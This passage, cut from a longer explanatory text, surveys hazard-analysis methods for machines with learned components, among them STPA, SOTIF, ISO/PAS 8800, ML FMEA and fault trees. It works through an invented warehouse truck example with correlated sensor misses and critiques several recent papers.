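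Many of the hazards SHARD identified concerned timing and order. For example, the arms might start moving before the patient is ready, or release her while she is still relying on them. The STPA identified 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of which Stefanakos and colleagues rated as high hazards. It also identified seven common user errors that could occur at any step, such as misreading a status indicator. Even when every component is working, a radiographer might approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins, or a patient might be in pain and unable to say so, or start to leave before the arms have returned to their resting position.

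The study is useful for comparing methods because it records which analysis led to each change in the requirements. The changes tightened all 19 existing requirements and added eight.

| | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing requirements tightened | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Most of the seven changes credited to STPA alone concern what people know. For example, the system must show when its reading of the patient's posture is still provisional and whether the radiographer or the software is responsible for moving to the next step. The 13 changes credited to SHARD alone are mostly checks by the machine, such as validating a planned movement before the arms carry it out.

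This division is less clear than the counts suggest. The researchers credit STPA alone with a check on the patient's wellbeing before each exposure and each major movement, but their SHARD table also recommends a mandatory check before each new step. The division also results partly from their decision to restrict STPA to human actions. The counts therefore can't show which method is better at finding hazards.

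Restricting STPA in this way may also have left a gap in the analysis. One revised requirement makes the arms slacken automatically when the system detects that the patient is in discomfort. A patient who winces while leaning on the arms could then lose some of her support. The SHARD analysis had identified the danger of releasing a patient too soon. Analysts doing a full STPA would have treated "reduce rigidity" as a command and considered when it is unsafe to give, and so would have examined the new requirement.

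Stefanakos and colleagues based the analysis on a model of the procedure and on expert opinion, not on a robot in clinical use, and they rated severity by judgement. They present the requirements as a starting point for testing, not as evidence that MammoBot is safe.

### Objections and replies

An analyst can find problems only among the controllers and connections in the control structure diagram. Yang, Di and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker FAW and the consultancy OMNEX call finding an appropriate control structure a key challenge of STPA.

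Leveson and Thomas reply that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference to the results, and the Austin event supports this. The car industry defines remote assistance as giving a car information or advice, so an analyst could draw the agent's "No" as either a permission or a piece of information. A permission would appear among the unsafe control actions, and information would appear in a loss scenario in which the software receives a wrong answer, but both lead to the same safeguards.

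The reply doesn't help when the analyst has left out a controller. Someone who drew only the car, its sensors and its software would not have examined the agent's answer. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few broad boxes and adding detail later, which makes it harder to forget a whole level, though an analyst still could.

They also concede that control diagrams don't usually capture physical relationships such as nearness or the spread of fire. When a pallet catches an electrician's ladder in a warehouse, for example, no command or feedback passes between the truck and the ladder, so the diagram gives the analyst no reason to consider this hazard. The analyst still needs to survey the surroundings.

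A more practical objection is that the lists get long. A fleet with 30 commands gives 120 combinations of command and type. If each one is unsafe in five situations, the analyst has 600 unsafe control actions, most of them with several loss scenarios. The analyst must also keep actions that already have safeguards, since STPA assumes the worst case. Leveson and Thomas defend this rule by pointing out that nobody would deliberately design a controller to give a dangerous command just because a backup might catch it.

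To keep the work manageable, they suggest grouping details at first and ranking the results by the losses they lead to. This ranking doesn't help much with the trucks, because nearly everything on the list could injure someone. They also report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods had found and many more, at much lower cost. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method, but an independent comparison would be more convincing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends more work on the method's costs and benefits before anyone decides whether AI developers should adopt it.

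STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can't show which of two hazards is more urgent. Suppose trucks stop with wrapping in a wheel twice a day, and once in 50 stops the planner restarts a truck while someone is still crouching beside it. That would happen about every 25 days. Suppose also that a fire breaks out once in 20 years, with a 1 in 100 chance that a truck is blocking an exit at the time. That would happen about once in 2,000 years. A blocked exit could kill more people, but a manager who can fix only one problem this month should fix the restart.

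Leveson and Thomas answer that nobody can calculate a meaningful failure probability for software or people, and that people are bad at judging how likely rare events are. They have seen project teams dismiss plausible scenarios as extremely unlikely. They also mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

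Figures can still be useful, even though the battery example shows the danger of trusting a single one. A warehouse can count how often its trucks stop with jammed wheels, and even a rough count helps in deciding what to fix first. The machinery law also requires a risk assessment, which includes judging how probable a harm is. It therefore makes sense to use STPA to find the dangerous commands and then estimate probabilities where data exist, without deleting a scenario just because its estimate is low.

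If a learned person detector misses the picker because of something in its training, the loss scenario stops at "the detector did not report her", and the analyst has to look for the cause inside the detector.

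## Tracing hazards to causes in the learned component

Suppose a warehouse truck does not slow down as it passes a picker kneeling at a rack, and its log contains no report of a person. The hazard is "person not detected".

The learned model is only one part of the camera's detector, so the analyst should first replay the recording to find out at which stage detection failed. A rack upright may have blocked the camera's view. If she was in view, the model gave her a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly she resembles a person, and the software around the model reports only scores above a threshold. If the threshold was 0.5 and she scored 0.42, a threshold of 0.4 would have detected her, but the trucks would also brake for more coats on hooks. The cause then lies partly in how the engineers set the threshold. If she scored 0.03, no workable threshold would have helped, and the analyst has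 to look at the model and how its developers made it. These figures are invented, like the others for the warehouse.

### Insufficiencies, triggers and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers cases like this one. In the standard's terms, the detector's weakness with kneeling people is the functional insufficiency, and a picker kneeling near the truck's path is the triggering condition. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises these terms.

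Separating the model's insufficiency from its trigger gives designers several ways to reduce the hazard. The developers can improve the model, which requires knowing why it fails. Even without knowing that, the warehouse can move fast-selling goods off the bottom shelves so that fewer people kneel, and the trucks can drive very slowly through any aisle where people are picking.

VDA divides the work into six steps: describe the intended function, look for unsafe scenarios, assess their effects, plan measures, test whether the measures work, and repeat. In the second step, which is the hardest, the standard sorts scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

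| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A picker in a yellow vest walks down a bright aisle | A picker kneels at a rack |
| Unknown | A fitter carries a rolled-up carpet, and the truck would stop for him | A cleaner leans into a deep bin with only her legs showing, and the truck would not stop |

Strictly speaking, nobody can give examples for the bottom row, because writing a scenario down makes it known. Khatun, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis*, call the unknown hazardous scenarios the most critical. They suggest starting from a known hazardous scenario and varying its details in simulation. A team could vary the kneeling picker's distance, the light and the size of the carton in her arms, and might discover that the detector also misses people who are bending over in dim light. That scenario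 would then be known, but the trucks would remain just as dangerous until someone changed the design.

A simulation varies only the details its programmers included, so if nobody modelled bins, no number of runs will reveal the cleaner. VDA similarly notes that the results of the whole procedure depend on the operating conditions the team assumed. Khatun and colleagues also propose using learned models to help find scenarios and rate their severity, exposure and controllability, but they present this as a concept, without a trial. The analyst would also have a second learned model to check.

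### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how its scope relates to that of the two older standards. If the truck were a car, a broken camera cable would fall under ISO 26262 and a failure to detect a kneeling person under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the AI system itself, including how the developers specified, trained and tested the model.

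The specification arranges this work as a cycle in which findings from use lead to new requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers should derive an AI system's safety requirements from sources that include the definition of its inputs, safety analyses and any insufficiencies that appear in operation. After the near miss with the picker, for example, the developers might add a requirement to detect kneeling people at up to 6 metres.

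Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm explain in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that the specification gives a dataset its own life cycle, with safety analyses of its requirements, design and implementation. They list nine properties that a safe dataset should have and discuss two in detail. One is completeness, which a dataset lacks if it contains no night pictures although the vehicle will drive at night. The other is independence between the training and test data. Developers violate it when they put neighbouring frames of one video into both sets, because some test pictures are then nearly identical to training pictures.

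A model can look much better than it is when its test data are not independent of its training data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which the same places appear in both the training and test data. When the researchers separated the data by location, the measured performance of models that draw road maps from sensor data fell significantly.

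The worked example by Abbaspour and colleagues shows how a dataset can meet its requirements and still leave the hazard in place. One requirement is for at least 10,000 fully labelled images, which a developer could satisfy with no pictures of anyone kneeling. Another sets a limit of 70% on how much of a pedestrian may be hidden from view. The tests accept a person who is 70.0% hidden and reject one who is 70.1% hidden, so they check that the dataset respects the limit but not whether the limit is right. A truck can still hit a picker who is 75% hidden, as she may be when only her head and shoulders show above a stack of cartons.

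*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the broader criticism that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into numerical targets for the AI component. The paper considers this unrealistic for cars that drive themselves under some conditions. The same difficulty would arise in the warehouse. To turn "no more than one person struck in ten years" into a permitted miss rate for the detector, engineers would need to know how often trucks meet people, how many of the detector's misses the scanner would catch and how often people jump clear.

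Forklifts aren't road vehicles, so their manufacturers can borrow from these documents but not apply them directly. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists two ISO technical reports that are more relevant to forklifts: the report on machine learning in machinery mentioned earlier, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers functional safety and AI systems in general.

### An FMEA that follows the model's life

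An annex to ISO 21448 calls for an analysis of how developers train a model, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists FMEA of the development process as one method. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, point out that such documents offer little guidance on how to do it. They adapt process FMEA, which manufacturing engineers use to identify how each production step could spoil a product. They apply it to eleven steps in producing a model, from requesting data to analysing feedback from use. Their template lists likely failures for each step, with causes and safeguards.

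*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) added to the original steps a step for labelling, in which people mark what each training picture contains, and a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing the system's hazards. The following table condenses the life of the truck's detector into six stages and covers only the hazard "person not detected".

| Stage | What goes wrong | Why the truck misses someone | Check |
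|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developers film only day shifts in summer | The pictures contain few kneeling people and no dark coats | Count pictures by posture, clothing and light, and compare with the scope statement |
| Labelling | Labellers skip people who are half hidden by cartons | The model learns to treat such people as background | A second person labels a sample of difficult pictures |
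| Training | Every person counts equally towards the training score | Errors on rare postures barely affect the score, so training does little to correct them | Track errors separately for each posture |
| Testing | Frames from one video are in both the training and test sets | A good score hides the misses | Separate the data by site and day |
| Integration | Engineers halve the picture size to save computing time | A distant kneeling person becomes too small to find | Repeat the tests on the finished truck |
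| Use | The company issues new dark coats | The clothing no longer resembles the training pictures | Investigate whenever the scanner finds something that the camera system did not report |

The testing error in the table doesn't cause any misses, but it prevents the developers from noticing misses that have earlier causes. An average can also hide them. Suppose the test pictures show 10,000 people, of whom 100 are kneeling. A model that misses 60 of the kneeling people and 99 of the others still finds 98.4% of everyone. Developers who didn't check the results for kneeling people separately might reasonably be pleased with that figure.

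FMEA's usual scores are awkward to apply to such errors. For a hydraulic hose, "occurrence" means how often hoses burst. A gap in the training data has no such rate, because either all 20 trucks have it or none do. Only how often someone kneels in front of a truck varies. Schmitt and colleagues introduced special scoring criteria for machine learning in the 2026 paper, after finding the traditional ones ambiguous.

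Schmitt and colleagues also advise against letting a model learn while in use, because its new behaviour would reach the road untested. The ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle includes continuous learning from real-world data, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). A manufacturer can follow both the advice and the standard by collecting pictures from the trucks, retraining the model in the office and testing the new version before releasing it.

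The first paper did not demonstrate the method's benefits, leaving that to future work. The second describes applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot and calls the method proven, but that is its developers' own judgement. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning engineers already know most of the safeguards in the template. They claim that it helps by having a team consider the safeguards in advance, in a form that lets a safety assessor see what the team left out.

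### Extending STPA to developers and layers

Analysts use FMEA to examine development steps one by one, whereas STPA can show what information the developers had when they made a decision. Few have used STPA that way. For *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Qi, Dong and colleagues searched for research that applied STPA to systems with learned components, found 144 papers, and kept the 31 that properly combined the two subjects. Self-driving road vehicles were the most common topic. Seventeen of the 31 modified STPA or combined it with another method, and the other 14 used it unchanged.

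Qi and colleagues identify two gaps in the 31 papers. Only two papers examined how developers built the system as well as how it operates, although learned errors often come from the data or the training. All 31 also treated a learned model as a single unit, without analysing what happens inside it. This is usually enough for conventional parts, because engineers understand how they work internally.

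DeepSTPA, the extended method from Qi and colleagues, adds to the control structure the developers who prepare data and train, evaluate and deploy the model, with each stage feeding into the next. It also adds the words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed" to the category of unsafe commands that a controller gives. In their main example, an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error, one unsafe control action is an incomplete reward function, where the developer forgot a secondary goal.

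For the truck, the corresponding action would be "developer approves the training pictures when almost nobody in them is kneeling". An analyst would then ask why a competent developer might do this. The developer may have received only the overall score of 98.4%, which gave her no reason to look further. This leads to a safety constraint that every test report must give results by posture. An analyst would find it harder to derive that constraint from a list of data problems alone.

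DeepSTPA also examines the model's internal layers. A neural network processes a picture in layers, and many of the early ones slide a small window across it to pick out features. One unsafe action that Qi and colleagues list is making the window, or the step between its positions, too large, so that the layer extracts too little information.

Suppose a person six metres from the picker is 90 pixels tall in the camera picture when standing and 40 when kneeling, and the network's layers together shrink the picture's height and width 32-fold. In the network's final grid, the standing person is then almost three cells tall and the kneeling person little more than one. An engineer can work this out from the network's design before training starts. Shrinking the picture only 16-fold would make the kneeling person two and a half cells tall, but the network would have four times as many cells to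 process in the final grid, which could delay detection.

Most of what matters in a trained network, however, is in the millions of numbers that training has adjusted, rather than in the network's design. No layer has a job such as "recognise knees" that an analyst could check. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a presentation from the engineering company Siemens, Zeller says that safety assurance is hard partly because people can't easily divide a learned model into functional blocks that they understand.

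Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA for learned systems, but their evidence is thin. They rated both methods themselves, judging that STPA finds hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", and they rated DeepSTPA higher on time, cost and difficulty. Their STPA example was another team's analysis of a basic braking system with sensors, a controller and actuators. They accept that a larger diagram produces a longer list, but they don't show that the added entries correspond to failures of a real system. Some of their remedies are also generic, such as replaying past experiences during training and balancing exploration against known good actions, which developers of this type of network normally do.

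### A simulated drone in the wind

Testing is another way to analyze a model that analysts can't divide into parts on paper. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applies testing to a *policy*, the rule a program learns through reinforcement learning for turning sensor readings into actions. Its example is a simulated quadcopter that delivers packages in a forest. A single network controls the whole flight, so an analyst has no separate controllers to draw.

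Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission by time into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They train the policy on the complete flight, then test it separately in each phase. For each phase they look for unsafe actions of the four STPA types, disturb the simulation to find when those actions occur, and use the results to set operating limits or change the training. The method allows for disturbances such as sensor noise, delayed motors and fog, while the published demonstration covers wind and different arrangements of trees in the obstacle-avoidance phase.

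Senczyszyn and colleagues start by defining hazards, one of which is the drone flying closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle. After 20 million training steps, they placed the drone in front of a tree with its target on the far side.

| Wind speed | Success with one tree |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone's success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s and obstacles that don't vary in size.

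The paper's results don't support this. The drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree even in the baseline runs, which had one tree and still air. By the paper's definition, the hazard had already occurred in the easiest conditions. The success rate did not reflect this because a drone that passed too close to the tree still counted as a success if it reached the other side.

The number of runs is also too small. All 20 baseline runs succeeded, but if the true failure rate were 14%, the chance of 20 successes in a row would still be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the results therefore can't exclude a failure rate of up to about 14%. At 4.5 m/s, the success rate was 95%. If Senczyszyn and colleagues again used 20 runs, that means one failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. Even if the failure rate is exactly 5% per tree, a drone that has to avoid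 ten trees per delivery would fail on about 40% of deliveries, assuming that each tree is an independent test.

The limit on obstacles is also hard to reconcile with the mission, since trees in a forest vary in size and grow in clusters. A drone that fails one time in ten with three trees in still air isn't ready to deliver packages in a forest.

Senczyszyn and colleagues planned to train the policy further, with 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left out the results for lack of space, so it is unknown whether the changes worked.

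The fall from 100% to 55% at 9 m/s is too large to be chance, and a developer who tested only in still air would have missed it. It is less clear that STPA was needed to find it, because anyone who tested the drone in wind would have seen the same fall, and the paper doesn't compare the method with an ordinary test programme. The division into phases helps mainly by showing where in the flight the problem occurs.

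### From a pattern of failures to a cause

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. Neither the manoeuvres nor the wind that triggered them explains why the policy behaved as it did. Senczyszyn and colleagues blame too little exposure to disturbances during training, which is plausible, but other explanations fit the same results. The simulated motors may be too weak to hold a course at 9 m/s, in which case more training won't help. Or the sensors may give the policy no sign of a gust until the drone has drifted. Flying the same simulated drone with a conventional hand-written controller would help to test the first alternative. Results after retraining would have tested their preferred explanation, but these are missing. They acknowledge that their method finds statistical correlations and that understanding of what causes the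 network's decisions remains limited.

Correlations can still be useful for safety. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents software that analyzes a perception model's errors and learns readable rules about the conditions in which they occur. For the truck, such a rule might be "if the light is low and the person is far away, detection is unreliable". The truck could slow down whenever the rule applied, even if nobody knew why it held. But the rule can contain only conditions that someone recorded. Suppose detection fails because pickers are kneeling, and they mostly kneel in the dimmest aisle. If nobody recorded posture, the rule will list low light instead, and the warehouse might install brighter lamps that don't make the kneeling pickers any safer.

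The analyst has to change one thing at a time to separate such explanations. The developers can photograph the same picker in the same spot, standing and kneeling, under bright and dim lamps. If her score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when she kneels but hardly changes with the light, posture is the likely trigger.

Finding out whether the training data caused the weakness takes a further experiment. Suppose the model misses 150 of 500 kneeling people in a separate test set. The developers add 2,000 pictures of kneeling people to the training data and retrain the model, and it now misses 20. Because any extra data might help a little, they also retrain the original model with 2,000 extra pictures of standing people, and this version misses 140. Training involves chance, so they should repeat both training runs a few times. If the difference persists, the shortage of kneeling people in the original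 training data was very probably a cause.

Even then, the developers don't know what the improved model responds to. It may have learned the shape of a kneeling body, or it may have learned to spot the knee pads that pickers wore in the new pictures. Testing it on photographs of people kneeling without knee pads would settle that question, but developers can only run such a test for a cue they have thought of. The 20 people whom the model still misses may have nothing visible in common. The analyst can't identify a cause for those misses and can record only the measured miss rate of 4% and a description of the pictures used to measure it.

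## Building fault trees that include learned components

A truck whose camera system misses 4% of kneeling people will hit fewer than 4% of them, because the scanner may still detect them and some will get out of the way. Engineers often use a fault tree to combine the probabilities of such events. They first used the method in 1961 to study a missile launch control system. According to *PFL* (2023), a paper on a probabilistic logic for fault trees, US aviation and nuclear regulators now require it.

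### How a fault tree works

The analyst starts with one unwanted event, the *top event*, and asks what could directly cause it. An OR gate joins the causes if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them if they must all happen together. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until reaching *basic events*, which need no further explanation.

The tree below covers a single encounter, in which a person comes into a truck's path. Its probabilities are invented, like the other figures for the warehouse.

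- **Truck strikes a person** (AND)
  - Person does not get clear: 1 in 4
  - Truck does not stop in time (OR)
    - Brakes fail: 1 in a million
    - Person steps out too close for any truck to stop: 2 in a million
    - Neither sensor system reports the person (AND)
      - Scanner misses the person: 1 in 1,000
      - Camera system misses the person: 1 in 1,000

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of basic events that causes the top event but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has three. Each combines the person's failure to get clear with either failed brakes, a step too close to the truck, or a miss by both sensor systems.

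Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, sets out the formulas for the gates. If events A and B are independent, then:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction in the OR formula keeps cases in which both events happen from being counted twice. It hardly matters for rare events, so analysts often add the probabilities without it, which slightly overestimates the risk. In the warehouse, the probability that both sensor systems miss someone is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million per encounter. Adding the probabilities for the brakes and the late step gives a 4 in a million chance that the truck doesn't stop in time. The person fails to get clear in a quarter of those cases, so a truck strikes someone in 1 encounter in a million. At 1,000 encounters a day, that is once in 1,000 days.

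Autonomous machines can complicate a fault tree's logic, because a safeguard that works may also cause harm. If the top event were "truck or load injures a person", one branch would contain a hard stop that succeeds while the load is raised. Jahanian gives a similar example of a gas pipe, in which a valve that closes correctly after a leak can let pressure build up behind it. Such trees need a NOT gate, and the usual shortcuts for estimating the top event may no longer be valid. In his example, the results vary by about 5% between methods, but he warns that the gap could be larger in a big tree.

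### Why a learned detector is a poor basic event

Brakes suit a fault tree well. If a hidden brake fault develops once in 4 million hours and each truck tests its brakes every 8 hours, a fault stays hidden for 4 hours on average. The brakes are therefore faulty for 4 hours in every 4 million, or a millionth of the time. This calculation works because the fault rate is much the same in every aisle.

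A detector's miss rate varies with the people and surroundings in view. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, found that they missed significantly more people when any joint was hidden. They had the most trouble when the lower body was hidden, as when someone stands behind a low, wide obstacle. They also missed more people seen from the side than from the front or back. The warehouse's figure of 1 in 1,000 is therefore an average over a particular mix of people and places. If the warehouse starts stacking cartons at waist height along the aisles, the average will probably rise, even if the trucks stay the same.

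Developers often measure a camera-based detector's misses per frame, which causes a further difficulty. The truck's detector should report people from 6 metres away. At 2 m/s the truck needs 2 metres to stop, leaving 4 metres, or 2 seconds, to detect someone. At ten frames a second, the detector gets 20 chances. If it misses a person in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of 20 misses in a row is 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. At 1,000 encounters a day, the detector would miss someone in all 20 frames about once in 20 billion times the age of the universe.

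The result is absurd because a picker who is kneeling in one frame is still kneeling a tenth of a second later, in the same coat and the same light. Suppose the detector always misses 1 person in 20 and never misses anyone else. Its miss rate per frame is still 5%, but the probability that it misses a person in all 20 frames is now also 5%.

Real detectors fall between these extremes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume as a rule of thumb that a car's frames are strongly correlated if it has moved less than a metre between them, and hardly correlated after 10 metres. By that rule, the truck's 4 metres give it at most about four independent chances to detect someone. With four chances, the probability of missing the person every time would be 1 in 160,000, but four is probably too high an estimate for a picker who stays on her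 knees. Longer recordings don't necessarily solve the problem. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that a dataset can contain fewer independent units than sequences, because several sequences may come from one recording.

The analyst should therefore count encounters instead of frames, and define the basic event as "camera system misses the person for so long that the truck can't stop in time". Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from the chipmaker Intel, considers a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames, and argues that only misses that could lead to a safety incident should count as failures. This is sensible, but it makes the basic event depend on the truck's speed and brakes as well as on the detector.

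### Fog at the cold-store door

Even with well-defined events, the AND gate for the two sensor systems is only as good as the assumption of independence. Suppose 1% of encounters take place at the door of a cold store, where warm air meets cold air and fog forms. In the fog, the scanner and the camera system each miss 5% of people. Their overall averages are still 1 in 1,000, so anyone who tested each one separately would get the same figures as before. The double-miss rate, however, changes considerably:

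1. Fog contributes 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to each system's average miss rate of 0.001.
2. The remaining 0.0005 comes from the 99% of encounters in clear air, so the miss rate there is 0.0005 ÷ 0.99 = 0.000505.
3. In fog, both systems miss the same person with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Fog therefore contributes 0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.000025, or 25 double misses per million encounters.
4. In clear air, both miss the same person with a probability of 0.000505 × 0.000505 = 0.000000255. Clear air contributes 0.99 times that, or about 0.25 per million.
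5. The total is about 25 per million, 25 times the estimate that assumed independence.

With this figure in the tree, a truck strikes someone about every 140 days instead of every 1,000. People also see the trucks later in fog. If half of them fail to get out of the way in fog, instead of a quarter, the interval falls to about 75 days. The calculation still assumes that the two systems miss people independently in fog. If they always missed the same people there, fog alone would cause 500 double misses per million encounters.

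*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) accepts that fog affects both cameras and lidar, but argues that it affects them differently. A camera may miss an object, whereas a lidar may report one that isn't there because its light reflects off particles in the air. If the truck's scanner behaved like that, fog would cause needless stops at the cold-store door, but not collisions from both sensors missing a person. However, managers tired of the false stops might ask the supplier to filter out weak reflections, and the filter could also remove reflections from a person in dark trousers. Settling the question requires testing the scanner in fog with the settings the warehouse uses.

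### What researchers have measured

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same driving scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. They don't report a correlation, but their figures can be used to check whether the two detectors miss objects independently. If they did, the share of objects missed by both would equal the product of the two miss rates, shown in the fourth column below.

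| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

At every distance, the two detectors missed the same object more often than they would if their misses were independent. Across all distances, both missed 37.1% of pedestrians, compared with the 29.4% expected under independence.

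The ratio can't be large when misses are so common, so correlation is a fairer way to compare this excess of less than double with the fog example. Correlation is 0 when misses are unrelated and 1 when two detectors always miss the same things. Gottschalk and colleagues show that if two detectors have the same small miss rate p and a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss is about ρp + p². The correlation is only about 0.024 in the fog example, but the figures from Cao and colleagues give about 0.16 within 10 metres. If two systems each missed 1 person in 1,000 and had a correlation of 0.16, they would both miss about 160 people in a million.

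That last step is speculative, since nobody knows whether the correlation would stay the same in much better detectors. Cao and colleagues count as missed any object whose reported position overlaps too little with the true one, and some of the objects must have been almost invisible to both sensors. They also left out weather and lighting, so we can't tell from their data what fog does. Unlike their lidar, the truck's scanner measures a single plane and uses no learned model.

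Different sensors have partly different weaknesses. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that camera detectors depended more on a pedestrian's distance and apparent size, and lidar detectors more on whether the pedestrian was moving. Two learned detectors that use the same sensor are likely to share more weaknesses. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise letters and everyday objects, and measured correlations between their errors of 0.57 to 0.74. Training the two networks on different pictures reduced the correlation somewhat, while changing their design made almost no difference. A special training method could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse. These were toy problems with simple networks, so the numbers shouldn't be used in a real fault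 tree, but they do suggest that independence needs evidence.

### Remedies and the data they need

Few published fault trees include a learned component. *A Systematic Review on Risk Management and Enhancing Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers 33 studies and lists limited modelling of faults across a vehicle's layers as a persistent gap. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives a medical example. The top event is the wrong treatment of a patient, and an AND gate joins a faulty output from the model with the physicians' failure to recognise the error. These two events may well be dependent, since plausible errors are harder to notice.

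The simplest remedy is to split the tree by condition, with one branch for fog and another for clear air, as in the calculation above. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) do this for self-driving cars, splitting a probability tree that runs from perception errors to collisions by type of driving, speed range and type of error. In each branch they multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the traffic situation turns an error into a collision. They then weight the branches by how often they occur and sum them. For lane following on German motorways, they conclude that an average of a million hours between collisions requires a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵.

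Oboril and colleagues need recordings that show how often perception fails and records of ordinary traffic that show how often a failure would matter. Within each branch, they treat whether perception fails as independent of whether a failure would matter. Heavy spray could break that assumption because it both hides the car in front and lengthens the braking distance, so the analyst would need another branch for it.

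Splitting the warehouse tree shows that fog causes 99% of the double misses, so keeping the trucks away from the cold-store door in fog would cut the rate from 25 per million to about 0.25. To show with 95% confidence that both systems miss the same person in no more than 0.25% of foggy encounters, the warehouse would need about 1,200 such encounters without a double miss. At ten a day, that would take four months, although tests with dummies could be quicker. Splitting the tree helps only with triggering conditions that someone has already identified.

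Analysts who suspect a shared cause but can't name it can use a *common-cause factor*, usually written β, which is the assumed share of each component's failures that also disable the other component. If each component fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is roughly βp + p². Even conventional hardware can need this correction. In Jahanian's worked example of an industrial safety system, simultaneous failure of two identical valves accounts for about 95% of the total failure probability, and he calculates it by simply multiplying the valves' individual failure probabilities. If 5% of each valve's failures had a shared cause, the total would be about eight times as high.

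In the fog example, β would be about 2.4%, but the warehouse can't look this figure up and would have to estimate it by counting double misses. It could expect one about every 40 days, or about ten in 400 days, and a count of ten is compatible with a true average of anything from 5 to 18. Double misses also appear in neither system's log, so finding them would take an independent record, such as ceiling camera footage that people check.

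A *Bayesian network* can represent several shared causes at once. The analyst draws arrows from each cause to the events it influences, and gives each event a table listing its probability for every combination of its causes. In the warehouse, arrows would run from fog to the scanner's misses, the camera system's misses and the person's failure to get out of the way.

The analyst can also use the network to reason backwards. Half of the camera system's misses happen in fog, so once it has missed someone, the probability of fog rises from 1% to 50%. The probability that the scanner misses the same person is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.0005, or about 2.5% instead of 0.1%. Multiplying this by the camera system's own miss rate of 0.001 gives 25 in a million, as before.

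The tables grow quickly. If the camera system's misses depend on three states of the air, three light levels and five postures, its table has 45 rows. Supporting a claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss for each row, or 135,000 in all. Some rows will also describe situations that rarely occur. In practice, experts would have to guess some entries.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) uses a related diagram while the vehicle is driving. The diagram links possible failures of the lidar, camera and radar detectors to tests that compare their outputs in pairs, and disagreements are used to work out which detector is wrong. This can expose a miss by one detector, but if the lidar and camera detectors both miss a person, comparing those two won't reveal it. *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) lists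 several other extensions, including fault trees with dependent events. Such extensions let the analyst include the dependence in the tree, but someone still has to measure it.

### Do the numbers mislead?

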